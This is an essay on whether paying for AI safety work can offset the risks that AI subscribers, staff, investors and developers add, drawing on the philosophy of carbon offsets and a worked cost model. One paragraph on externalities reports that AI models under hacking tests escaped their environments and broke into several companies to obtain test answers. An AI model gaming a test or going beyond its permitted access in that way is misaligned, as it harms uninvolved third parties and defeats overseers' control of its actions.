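# Whether funding safety work can offset the externalities of frontier AI development

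## The offset argument and its six premises

Moral offsetting means making up for a harm by doing something that prevents or removes at least as much harm. Its best-known form is carbon offsetting, in which a traveller might pay a company to cut greenhouse gas emissions by the amount their flight adds. In recent years some people have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. They think the companies building the most capable AI models put everyone else at risk, and that whoever buys from these companies, works for them or invests in them adds a little to that risk. Paying for research and policy work on AI safety might cancel what they add. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its *Moral offsetting* page includes posts from March 2023 and October 2025 on how to offset a chatbot subscription.

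One such person is the example from here on. She pays $20 a month ($240 a year) for a chatbot and donates to an AI safety charity every year.

### Frontier developers and their externalities

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. California's AI safety bill, SB 53, defines the term more exactly as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill became law on 29 September 2025, according to the AGORA legislation database's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

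Such a company trains a general model on a very large amount of data, trains it further for particular uses, and then runs it each time a user sends a request. It sells access and spends part of the revenue on training the next, more capable model. This spending connects the subscriber to any harm, because her $240 pays, to a tiny extent, for capability research, which is work that enables AI models to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply.

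An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the traditional example of a polluting factory. The owner counts the cost of production but not the neighbours' medical bills, their lower quality of life or the lost business in local tourism. Since the price of the goods does not include those costs, the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to bear them. Externalities can also be good. Research, including safety research, adds to a common stock of knowledge that people who never paid for it can use.

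*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses eight kinds of harm from AI that might qualify, from electricity bills near data centres to discrimination. Three matter most for the offset argument.

The most serious externality is the risk of catastrophe, for instance if people lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to build a biological weapon. A catastrophe would harm the developer's own staff too, but the developer collects the gains from a new model while everyone bears the risk, including people not yet born. In a speech for the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh points out that extinction would destroy all future welfare, and he lists externalities between generations among the reasons institutions probably spend too little on preventing it.

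Software attacks are a more ordinary case, and they have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped their test environment and broken into other companies, at least five according to Semafor's *Anthropic says its AI model hacked three companies* (2026). The models broke in to get the answers to the test. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had hacked three companies during tests. None of the three had noticed, and all were harmed by tests they had no part in.

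Job losses fit the definition less neatly. Faivre and Cen argue that one firm replacing some of its workers with software is not in itself an externality, but the combined effect of many firms doing so at once is. The same skills lose value across several occupations, so displaced workers cannot easily switch to another, and they spend less. The state collects less payroll tax just as more people need support.

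In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so these are not estimates of extinction risk. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and placed most of the responsibility on developers, governments and regulators. The risks are externalities because they fall largely on people other than those who cause them.

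### What counts as safety work

Safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to make harm from AI less likely or less severe. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) outlines the technical side. It covers ways of assessing risk, such as testing what a model can do and studying how people might lose control of it, and ways of building systems that do what their designers intend and verifying that they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also covers monitoring models and the resilience of society, meaning how well hospitals, banks or governments would cope when something goes wrong.

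Developers do much of this themselves, and the law now requires some of it. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about that risk, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect the model from theft.

The definition classifies work by its purpose, so a project can count as safety work even if it achieves nothing or makes models more capable. Not all safety work addresses all three externalities. For example, a charity that studies how to keep AI systems under human control does little for a translator who has lost her clients.

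### Four things a payment can be

People who defend payments like the subscriber's donation may have any of four things in mind, and an argument for one often doesn't support another.

An **offset** is an action meant to prevent or remove as much expected harm as another action by the same person adds. In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), the philosopher John Broome argues that people who emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, but get another tonne removed or keep it from being emitted, don't change the climate and so harm nobody through it. "Offsetting is not a sort of compensation," Broome writes, because no harm remains to compensate for. Thomas Foerster's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), a post on the blog Vacchablogga, compares this to fixing a car's brakes. Driving a car with bad brakes is wrong, but driving it is fine once they are fixed, because it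 is no longer dangerous.

The risk of a global catastrophe is like the climate in this respect. If the subscription raises that risk slightly and the donation lowers it by as much, everyone faces the same risk as before. Software attacks are different. The subscriber's money may help to fund a model that breaks into one hospital, while her charity saves another. The expected number of attacks is unchanged, but the first hospital has still been attacked. In the earlier paper *Moral Offsetting* (2019), Foerster reserves the term "moral offsetting" for cases like this, where the first act does harm even when combined with the second. People debating AI use "offset" for both kinds of case.

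**Compensation** is a benefit given to the people who were harmed, to make up for the harm. Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to come to a friend's game and takes the friend out to dinner instead. If the friend prefers the dinner, neither has cause to complain. The subscriber's gift to a safety charity is not compensation, because it does not go to the people harmed. To compensate them, she would have to send her money to the company whose data a model stole, or to the translator. Broome thinks compensation is hopeless for emissions, because the victims are a large fraction of humanity over a long period and nobody knows how much each is owed.

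A **price** for causing harm works by changing what the payer does. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the cost of the harm they do to others, so that they pollute only when the activity is worth its full cost. Suppose a government added a levy of $60 to the $240 subscription. Some users would cancel, which would reduce the harm even if the government spent the money on roads. Faivre and Cen note that revenue from such a tax goes to victims or prevention only if a legislature earmarks it. Insurance can have the same effect as a tax. For risks to human survival, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats developers' premiums as in effect a Pigouvian tax, since a payout after the catastrophe would be useless. A private donation can also act as a price. If the subscriber resolves to donate a dollar for every dollar she spends on the chatbot,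 it costs her twice as much, and she may cancel.

The subscriber could instead do an **unrelated good deed**, such as giving to a charity that fights malaria, and might do more good that way. According to Broome, a few hundred dollars spent on carbon offsets extends other people's lives by a day or two in total, while the same money spent on treating tuberculosis can add years or decades to one patient's life. Broome still holds that people ought to offset their emissions, because they owe it to others not to harm them, apart from any duty to improve the world. Foerster leaves open whether a good deed must resemble the bad one to make up for it. On the definition used here, a malaria donation is not an offset, however much good it does, because it does not reduce the risk from AI.

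### Who might offset

Users are the simplest case. Each contributes a minute share of a developer's revenue and has no say in how the developer spends it.

Employees and contractors contribute skill, which may matter more than their money. In *Is it ethical to work in AI content evaluation* (2025), an anonymous contractor who helps improve models' coding considers giving part of the pay to safety organisations. The contractor does not know whether or how the work affects the arrival of much more powerful AI. The contractor could also take only tasks that seem low-risk, but would then probably earn less and have less to give.

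Investors give a developer money it can spend before customers have paid it anything, and they profit if the company grows. The company decides what to train and when to release it. It can pay outsiders for safety work or do the work in-house, and several developers have publicly pledged to do one or the other. If a company foundation's endowment consists of the developer's shares, the growth that may add to the risk also increases the foundation's budget for reducing it.

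These people and organizations all contribute to the same models, so the same reduction in risk could be counted twice. If the subscriber claims a reduction as the offset for her $240, the developer cannot also claim it for its own share of the harm.

### The argument

Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects the thesis that emitting and then paying for offsets, at about $210 a year, is morally as good as not emitting. Baras calls this thesis "moral equivalence". The corresponding thesis about AI is that a person who adds to AI risk and pays for enough safety work does no more wrong than a person who does neither.

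Suppose, using invented figures, that the subscription adds one in a trillion to the probability of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so the subscription adds 0.008 expected deaths. If the donation lowers that probability by the same amount, it cancels the added expected deaths. The argument needs six premises to get from this calculation to the conclusion that she may keep her subscription with a clear conscience.

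1. *Cancelling the expected harm one adds is enough to make adding it acceptable.* Without this, a perfect cancellation would still leave open whether she had any right to expose strangers to the risk.
2. *That harm is finite, and it is possible to estimate it.* She has to decide how much to give, and while a carbon offsetter can match one tonne with another, she has no such unit to go by.
3. *Safety spending reduces harm of the same kind by at least as much.* The donation is only an input, and it cancels nothing until it buys a reduction in the risk that her subscription raised.
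4. *Developers do not respond by taking more risk.* If better safety methods lead a developer to release models sooner or give them more freedom, some of the reduction she paid for disappears.
5. *The reduction comes in time, and the harm is of a kind that people can make good.* Help that arrives after a catastrophe may be useless, and after an extinction, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes of legal liability, nobody would be alive to pay.
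6. *The spending is additional, and others can check it.* Her gift changes nothing if the charity's work would have gone ahead without it, and unless someone can check, neither she nor anyone else can tell whether that is so.

Someone who rejects one of these premises can still think the donation has some value. Foerster distinguishes total offsetting, which leaves no wrong, from partial offsetting, which leaves a smaller one. A subscriber whose gift cancels half the harm she adds has done better than one who gives nothing. But a developer that says its safety budget makes up for the risks it creates is claiming total offsetting, which requires all six premises.

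## Whether an offset makes it permissible to impose a risk

The first premise is that adding expected harm is acceptable if one cancels it. Suppose the rest of the argument works, so that the subscriber's donation lowers the risk by exactly as much as her subscription raises it. (Real carbon credits often fall short of this, and safety donations may too.) She could still be doing something wrong. Most of the philosophy on this question is about carbon offsets.

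### Broome's argument

Broome distinguishes duties of justice, which we owe to particular people who have a right to them, from the duty of goodness, which is to make the world better and is owed to no one in particular. A surgeon who kills a hospital visitor and gives her organs to five patients saves four lives on balance, but still acts wrongly because the visitor had a right not to be killed.

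Broome thinks that emitting greenhouse gas usually breaks a duty of justice, because the harm is serious and emitters cause it knowingly, mostly for their own benefit, when they could easily avoid it. They also don't compensate the victims. The victims haven't consented either, but Broome leaves this off his list of reasons because he considers it too obvious. Most of this applies to the chatbot subscriber, who knows about the risk, pays for her own convenience and could easily cancel.

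The argument that offsetting removes the injustice has four steps.

1. For every tonne of carbon dioxide a traveller adds to the atmosphere, she causes another tonne to leave it.
2. Warming depends on the total amount of gas and not on which molecules are up there, so on balance she adds nothing to warming.
3. Someone who adds nothing to warming harms nobody through it.
4. Her emissions were unjust only because they harmed people, so they are no longer unjust.

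In *Carbon Offsetting*, Baras points out that this reasoning combines a claim about the world (the net result is the same as if she had stayed at home) with a moral claim (the net result is what matters). Premise 1 applies the moral claim to AI.

### The arsonist

*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, describes a man called Marvin who enjoys arson. He burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to a fire-safety organisation in low-income countries to prevent at least as many similar deaths. The net result is no worse than if he had done neither, but he has clearly still done something terrible.

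A defender of carbon offsets has to explain how the traveller differs from Marvin. The natural answer is that she prevents her harm, while he harms some people and helps others. Similarly, you have no injury to complain of if someone drops a brick over your foot and catches it in time, but you do if it lands and they donate to a charity that protects other people's feet.

John and colleagues argue that carbon offsets are like the donation to the bricklayers. Weather is chaotic, so moving even a few kilograms of gas changes where storms form decades later. A flight over the Atlantic in May sets off one chain of changes, and planting trees in the Congo Basin in June sets off another, which doesn't undo the first. Some people will die in storms that would otherwise have missed them, and others will escape storms that would have killed them.

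Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, uses this point against Broome's own idea of justice. Suppose the traveller's emissions cause a storm, and her trees don't stop it but may prevent a drought elsewhere that would have harmed different people. If she owes it to each person not to harm them, preventing the drought doesn't fulfil her duty to the storm's victims. Elson (2024) says in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* that Broome no longer holds the view in the 2012 lecture, and that his current view is closer to Elson's own defence of offsets, which is based on risk.

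### Making a difference to who is harmed, and making someone's prospects worse

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity offer that kind of defence. Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when a person can act permissibly overall by pairing an action that imposes too much risk with one that reduces risk by the same amount. *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, their reply to Stefánsson, starts with a lottery. Everyone's number is in a bag, and the person whose number is drawn will suffer some harm. If you shake the bag just before the draw, you almost certainly change who suffers, but everyone's chance of being harmed stays the same, so you have imposed no risk on anyone.

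They then compare three people boating on a river that supplies a downstream town's drinking water. Meg's motor boat leaks a toxin, but she runs a machine that removes the same amount from the river. Peg rows, which leaks nothing but stirs up toxin already there. Meg and Peg may each change who gets ill, but neither raises anyone's risk of illness. Greg also takes out a motor boat, but he runs his extractor in a different river. He has made the first town's prospects worse and another town's better, and it's hard to see how he could justify that to the first town.

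Stefánsson thinks that people who offset their emissions are like Greg. Barry and Cullity think these people can be like Meg if they buy enough offsets at the right times. Somebody will probably suffer who would otherwise have escaped, but at the time of acting no one is more likely to lose than to gain. The relevant probabilities are those that the available evidence supports, as when we judge whether someone was reckless. Firing a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if a ballistics expert could have known that the bullet would miss.

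John and colleagues describe a case that counts against this. Carolina, a mercenary, fires several rounds almost straight up so that they will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. She has still acted very wrongly, even though nobody's overall risk has increased.

One could reply that Carolina was trying to kill people and the traveller isn't. Byrne's *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk from four in eight to four in six. Then she steals a bullet, which lowers it to three in six,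 the same as at the start. If Ben dies, the gunman killed him, and Annie has not wronged him. But suppose Annie fires a bullet into the air and stops somebody else from firing one. If hers comes down on Ben, she killed him, and preventing the other shot doesn't excuse her.

On Byrne's view, an offset makes it permissible to raise the risk that someone will die, but not to kill them. The increase in risk and the offsetting reduction must also both come before the danger has played out. For example, protecting Ben from one gunman in the morning doesn't entitle Annie to help another gunman in the afternoon.

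Byrne's account fits Carolina and the traveller well but is harsher on Meg. If Ben drinks toxin from her boat, she has poisoned him, however much she extracted. The account also distinguishes the subscriber from the developer, who otherwise look alike in the offset argument. The subscriber resembles Annie with the revolvers, because she slightly raises a risk that other people create. A developer whose own model causes the deaths looks more like the person who fired the bullet.

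### Paying someone else not to cause harm

Barry and Cullity distinguish two ways to offset a tonne of carbon. *Sequestering* takes gas out of the atmosphere, as trees do, and *forestalling* stops someone else from emitting, for example by giving a household a cleaner stove. They think that only sequestering can generally make the original emission permissible.

In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey uses a boating example to explain Barry and Cullity's reasoning. Each trip releases 100 units of toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. A boater pays his neighbour Ned, who is about to go out, to stay at home, then goes out himself. The river contains no more toxin than if Ned had gone, but the boater has replaced Ned as the person poisoning it. Barry and Cullity think the right comparison is with a river that neither man has polluted,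 and by that standard the boater has added one expected death.

They also refuse credit for reducing a risk that one already had a duty to reduce. If the town hires the boater to extract 100 units, he can't also claim that the extraction offsets a trip of his own. Similarly, a developer that accepts a government grant for safety research can't claim that the research offsets the risks it imposes.

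Berkey agrees that the boater shouldn't profit from Ned's bad intentions but thinks a flat ban on forestalling goes too far. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units. The boater has $100, which would pay for extracting 100 units, and Ned would stay at home for $50. If the boater spends everything on extraction, both boats go out and the river ends up with 1,100 units. The total is the same if he pays Ned and keeps the other $50. If he pays Ned and spends the remaining $50 on extraction, the total is 1,050. The people downstream should prefer this last option, but on Barry and Cullity's view it is wrong, while spending all $100 on extraction is permissible.

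Berkey therefore proposes two conditions. The person imposing the risk must spend at least what it would cost to remove that risk by sequestering, and must spend the money in whatever way most reduces the total risk. If sequestering is impossible at any price, buying off Ned doesn't make the trip permissible. This seems the better rule. It preserves what was right in the objection to the boater, that he was using someone else's wrongdoing to justify his trip at little expense, and it doesn't leave the town with dirtier water for the sake of a principle.

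### Two ways for a developer to pay for safety

Suppose a developer and a rival have each trained a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon.

The developer might pay for work that removes the dangerous ability from its own model before anyone outside the company can use it, so that the danger never reaches the public. John and colleagues would call this preventing the harm, as when a factory puts a filter on its own smokestack. Nobody in this debate has a reason to object to it, but it is hardly an offset, since the developer has made its own product safer. The developer also can't use the same work again to make up for a different danger, such as the next model's.

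Or the developer might release its model unchanged and pay for the work on the rival's. There is then one dangerous model, as there would have been if the developer had never trained anything. This is forestalling, and the developer is in Ned's position. Baras adds that the rival ought to have fixed its own model, and that paying people to do their duty counts for less than undoing one's own harm. Baras thinks the payer in a similar case, about a polluted reservoir, would still owe the victims compensation.

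Under Berkey's conditions, fixing the rival's model could count as an offset only if the developer spent at least as much as it would cost to make its own model safe, and only if no other use of the money would reduce the risk more. If nobody yet knows how to remove a danger, there is no such cost to match. The developer is then like a boater on a river for which no one has invented an extractor, and it should not release its model on the grounds that it has fixed its rival's.

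The subscriber can't make such a clear choice, because a research charity publishes its methods, and the developer she pays, its rivals, or both may use them. Other charities help hospitals withstand attacks. That is closer to sequestering than it looks, because it works no matter whose model enabled the attack and doesn't rely on anyone giving up a plan they shouldn't have had.

### When everyone shares the risk

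Stefánsson's objection depends on one group of people losing and another gaining, but for human extinction there may be only one group.

If the research that the subscription helped to fund caused a catastrophe that killed everybody, the victims would be the same people her donation would save if it prevented such a catastrophe. The subscription makes each of them slightly less safe and the donation makes each of them safer by the same amount, so nobody is put at greater risk to protect someone else. Carolina's crowd was different, because her bullets would kill one civilian while her vest saved another. On this point, the offset argument is stronger for extinction from AI than for carbon, where the argument began.

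This holds only if the two changes in risk come at about the same time. Barry and Cullity admit that offsets usually lag behind emissions, and so move some risk from later people to earlier ones. They think this effect is tiny for carbon, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. They calculate that offsetting a lifetime's emissions with an average delay of one year cuts the expected harm from about six months of lost life to about four hours. The delay matters more for AI if a catastrophe could come within a few years. A donation that pays for results in five years would then leave people exposed in the meantime, and some of those who gain from it aren't born yet.

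A catastrophe short of extinction would leave survivors. If an engineered pandemic killed a million people, they would not be the same people who would have died in another pandemic that the donation prevented. If nobody can say in advance who the victims would be, the case raises the same dispute between Barry and Cullity, who consider everyone's chances of being harmed, and Stefánsson, who considers the victims.

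Elson reports a variation on the lottery, by Stefánsson and Willners, that uses two bags. A draw from one decides who is harmed, and a draw from the other decides who benefits. Stefánsson and Willners think there is strong moral reason not to draw from both, because the person harmed will almost never be the one who benefits. Software attacks have a similar structure when a model breaks into one hospital and a charity protects another. If every hospital is equally likely to be attacked and equally likely to be helped, none has worse prospects than before. If the charity works only in rich countries, hospitals elsewhere face the added risk without the help, like the town on Greg's first river.

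With jobs, it is usually clear in advance who stands to lose. Translators, for example, know that language models threaten their work. If a developer pays to retrain accountants, the number of people in work may stay the same, but the translators' prospects are still worse, so the problem of different victims applies fully. The developer could solve it only by helping translators, and if that help came after they had lost their clients, it would be compensation rather than an offset.

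### Risk without consent

Nobody asked the people who bear these risks, though asking might seem unnecessary if an offset left everyone's prospects unchanged. Elson tests this by asking whether everybody could reasonably accept the arrangement without knowing who will lose by it, and argues that they could accept a draw from both bags because their risk is no higher. They could not accept extra risk for someone else's mere pleasure, though they might for something important, such as a medical evacuation flight. AI developers could therefore also argue that the benefits of AI justify some risk with or without an offset, but that separate argument would have to succeed without premise 1.

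Elson concedes that the test fails if offsetting moves risk onto people who live earlier. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024), a reply to Elson, makes the same point about delay. It also suggests that there is a defensible default, which could justify not emitting even for someone who plans to offset. The default is even clearer for AI, because nobody has to train a frontier model, whereas everyone affects the weather just by living.

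People who would accept an unchanged risk may also disagree about what counts as unchanged. The subscriber can only estimate how much harm she adds and removes. Baras cites an argument by the philosopher Lara Buchak that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes, and that it is unfair to gamble on behalf of strangers as if they were all willing to take risks. On that view, an expected balance of zero is not enough, and a person offsetting should give more than she thinks is needed in case her estimate is wrong. Consent matters more for a developer than for the subscriber, because the developer's estimate affects everyone and it has a large financial stake in the answer.

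### How large a wrong an offset can cover

If an offset can excuse a small risk, perhaps it can excuse a large one. In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell considers someone who eats a steak, causing 10 units of expected harm to some future cow, and gives $50 to an animal charity, creating 50 units of well-being. If only the total matters, this is at least as good as not eating the steak and giving nothing, so if the second option is permissible, the first should be too. But the same reasoning would allow theft or torture if the donation were large enough.

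Askell gives three replies. The worse the act, the less likely that doing it and offsetting it is the best option. A society in which people did wrong and offset it would be terrible to live in. And someone who becomes the kind of person who offsets their wrongs will probably do more harm over a lifetime. Askell concludes that in practice we may offset trivial wrongs at most, but admits that all three replies depend on how the world happens to be, which should trouble anyone who thinks only the total matters.

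John and colleagues turn the worry into a proof. It concerns offsets that help people other than those harmed, and it shows that these five claims can't all be true:

- At least one wrong act becomes permissible with such an offset.
- Some acts are too wrong for any offset.
- If an offset can excuse one act, some offset can excuse an act that is only negligibly worse.
- If one act is at least as wrong as another, and that one at least as wrong as a third, then the first is at least as wrong as the third.
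- Between any two acts that clearly differ in how wrong they are, there is a possible act that falls in between.

A series of acts can run from giving someone a paper cut to murder, with the chance of killing rising steadily in between. If an offset can excuse an act near the start, it can excuse the next, and so on up to murder. John and colleagues think the most plausible way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that offsets of this kind can ever excuse an act, including those near the start.

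The subscriber and the developer both fall somewhere along that row. Anyone who says that the subscriber may offset one chance in a trillion, but that a developer may not offset one in a hundred, has to say where the line falls and why. Laws often draw such lines, as California does with its threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A law can be a little arbitrary because people need a clear rule, but it is odd for an act to go from morally permissible to impermissible because of such a small difference. Still, the proof doesn't apply to a developer who fixes its own model, and it has less force when the risk is extinction, where the people harmed and the people helped are the same.

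### Doing the most good instead

Some people object that offsetting is the wrong thing to require. Stefánsson estimates that $6,000 would offset an average American's lifetime emissions and save between half a year and seven years of life in total. The same money given to a malaria charity would be expected to save one or two lives, mostly of young children, who would gain more than 57 years each. Stefánsson concludes that someone who has emitted has stronger reason to give to the malaria charity than to offset.

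Some effective altruists object to the habit of thinking in terms of offsets as well, because it directs people's attention to the harm they personally cause, when much of the world's suffering is nobody's fault. It is also unclear what an offset should match. A person who drinks milk from a badly treated cow could try to help that cow, cows in general, all farmed animals, or whoever needs help most. Others in the movement reply that people who give a fixed share of their income to the best charities may spend the rest as they like, and that an offset is at least a better use of that money than another luxury.

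Broome answers Stefánsson's complaint by arguing that a person who emits without offsetting and gives the money to a better charity does more good but treats someone unjustly, which morality doesn't normally allow. Stefánsson replies that offsetting doesn't remove the injustice either, since it helps the wrong people, so the only remaining reason to offset is the good it does, and malaria nets do more. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) takes a middle position. Offsetting may meet some of the duties a person owes to particular others, even if it doesn't meet them all, and this can be reason enough to prefer it.

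Barry and Cullity point out that there are more options than Stefánsson's comparison suggests. A person who wants some fun could emit and offset, emit and give to a better charity, or choose a cheaper hobby and donate what she saves. If emitting without an offset imposes a serious risk, giving to somebody else doesn't justify it. But she still has to explain why she didn't choose the cheaper hobby. The subscriber faces the same question, since she could cancel and add the $240 to what she already gives.

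*Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* (2016) argues that when the people put at risk are unjustly well off, they have a weaker claim to have limited money spent on them, and helping people in poor countries may sometimes come first. Among the risks from AI, this could apply to attacks on wealthy firms, but it hardly applies to extinction, which would kill the poor as well.

The subscriber may believe that AI safety is also the best cause she could give to. But then, as Baras says of climate charities, her reason to give has nothing to do with her own contribution to the problem. It would be just as strong if she had never used a chatbot, and it would remain after she had given enough to offset her harm.

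### Which moral views support the premise

Whether premise 1 is true depends on the kind of harm and on what makes imposing a risk wrong. The table applies four views on the latter to the cases above, assuming that the offset is large enough and comes in time.

| What an offset must achieve | Fixing one's own model before release | Fixing a rival's model, when both could cause extinction | Protecting some people from attacks or job losses while causing them for others |
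|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm is no greater (the harm-based view in *Can we offset immorality?*) | Works | Works | Works |
| Nobody's risk is higher (Elson) | Works | Works | Works only if no group is likelier to lose |
| Nobody's risk is higher, with no credit for stopping other people's wrongdoing (Barry and Cullity) | Works | Fails | Works only if no group is likelier to lose |
| The act itself ends up harming nobody (John and colleagues) | Works | Fails | Fails |

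Someone who thinks we must always do the most good we can will usually reject the premise, because the subscriber could donate without subscribing. But John and colleagues note that if she would not donate unless she subscribed, and can't change that about herself, then she will either do both or do neither, and doing both may be better.

The first row of the table also excuses Marvin, which is a good reason not to rely on that row. Without it, the premise is strongest where a developer removes a danger from its own model, and weakest for job losses, where the people harmed are easy to identify. The subscriber has a reasonable case that her donation works as an offset when it lowers a risk of extinction that she shares with everybody else. A developer that leaves its own model dangerous and pays for safety elsewhere has a much weaker case. Even where the offset fails, the subscriber may still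 have a duty to donate. John and colleagues suspect that offsets seem to work because people rightly feel that someone who has added to a risk ought to pay, and then conclude too quickly that whoever pays has done nothing wrong.

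## How large an offset would have to be

The second premise is that the harm a person adds is finite and that she can estimate it. AI risk has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so the subscriber has to compare the effect of a dollar paid to an AI developer with the effect of a dollar given to safety work.

### The break-even ratio

The *break-even ratio* is the expected harm that one more dollar of AI development adds, divided by the expected harm that one more dollar of safety work removes. If the development dollar adds 1 unit of harm and the safety dollar removes 20, the ratio is 0.05, so five cents of safety work offsets the harm from a dollar of development.

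The subscriber also has to know how much development her subscription causes. A dollar of revenue may cause less than a dollar of it, because running the chatbot uses up some of the money. It may cause more, if higher sales help the company to raise money from investors. Her donation should therefore be:

*subscription × development spending caused per dollar of subscription × break-even ratio*

The size of the offset depends on the harm done by a customer's next dollar, but the available figures are usually totals. Dividing the industry's whole harm by its whole budget gives the harm of an average dollar, and the harm of the next dollar may be quite different. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors its customers want more computing power than it has. If one customer cancels, the company can sell that capacity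 to another, and its revenue may barely fall.

On the safety side, people disagree about whether the average overstates or understates what an extra dollar would achieve. Some argue that safety gets so little money compared with development that good projects must be going unfunded. Others reply that large foundations have already funded the best ones, so a small donor can only fund what they turned down. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of donors by a platform that itself makes grants, offers a little evidence for the first view. One new fund received 581 applications in 2026 and had $1 million to give. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but it funded only 33. The fund could probably have put another $1 million to use, though a reviewer's endorsement is much weaker evidence than a measured reduction in risk.

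Headcounts can mislead in the same way. Suppose there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme adds 500 people to each group. The programme lowers the risk only if the 500 new safety researchers remove more harm than the 500 new capability researchers add. The ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1 whether or not they do, yet some defenders of such programmes count that fall as a clear improvement.

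### A model of the $20 subscription

In October 2025, a chatbot subscriber who also donates to AI safety built a simple four-step model of how much subscribers should give.

1. A dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation. The central estimate is $7, a typical multiple of revenue for a start-up. It could be as high as $36, the multiple at which Anthropic had recently raised money, or close to zero if investors care only about future products.
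2. The company raises between 5% and 20% of its valuation from investors and spends it.
3. Dividing that extra spending by the whole industry's spending, which the model puts at $66 billion for 2026, gives the subscriber's share of the harm.
4. Multiplying this share by what it would cost to cancel the industry's entire harm gives the donation. The model assumes that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough.

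The subscriber is responsible for a fraction of the industry's total harm, however large that harm is, and pays the same fraction of the cost of removing it. The model therefore doesn't need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The simulation's median estimate of the required offset is $0.06 per dollar of subscription, and its mean is $0.87. For a subscription of $240 a year, that is $14 at the median or $209 at the mean. The model's builder chose $1 per dollar as a round number.

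With middling inputs, $1 of revenue adds $7 of valuation and, at 10%, $0.70 of spending. The middle of the range for the full cost is about $1.7 billion (32 times $55 million), so the result is $0.70 × 1.7 ÷ 66, or about $0.02 per dollar of revenue. Taking the top of every stated range gives $36 of valuation, $7.20 of spending and a full cost of $10 billion, or $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

So the mean is four fifths of the highest figure that the stated ranges allow. Since the median is only $0.06, at least half of the simulation's runs come out at or below that, and some of the others must go far above the $1.09 maximum to produce such a high mean. Squiggle, the language the model is written in, normally allows this, because it treats "5 to 20" as a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value and lets the rest fall outside. But if the valuation multiple runs from 1 to 36 and the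 other ranges are as stated, the mean is only about $0.04, so the simulation must be using a much wider spread than its description suggests.

Multiplying several uncertain numbers produces roughly a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the results follow this distribution, the highest 5% of runs account for about three quarters of the mean, and so for most of the $0.87 a subscriber gives.

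Whether she should use the mean depends on what produces the extreme runs. If her subscription does unusually great harm in those runs, they belong in the expected harm and the mean is the right figure. If safety work achieves very little in them, the mean is too high. Suppose a safety dollar is equally likely to remove ten times the harm of a subscription dollar or a tenth of it. To offset each subscription dollar, she would need to donate $0.10 in the first case and $10 in the second, an average of $5.05. But a safety dollar removes 5.05 times the harm on average, so donating $0.20 is enough to cancel the expected harm. Someone who doesn't want to gamble with strangers' safety might still give $10, which is enough in either case.

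The model has other weak points. Its figure for industry spending doesn't follow from its assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised about $63 billion, and if that was half the industry's money and would last 18 months, the industry would spend $84 billion a year. The model also assumes that money alone can make AI safe, which its builder calls "clearly false" but needs for the calculation. Finally, it assumes that more revenue for a developer is bad. Some people think that money for the most careful developer lowers the total risk, in which case that developer's customers have nothing to offset.

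### What the 2026 figures change

Anthropic has since published its accounts in order to sell shares to the public, which makes it possible to check several of these inputs.

In 2025 the company had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Investors were covering nearly two thirds of its costs, so it made sense to model revenue as something that attracts investment. In the first half of 2026 the loss was only $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion. Customers now cover almost all of the company's costs, but the model leaves out what the company does directly with their money. Tom's Hardware estimates that $0.66 of each dollar of revenue is left after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. Most of that goes to research. The $0.66 is an average over all customers, and heavy users of a subscription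 leave less.

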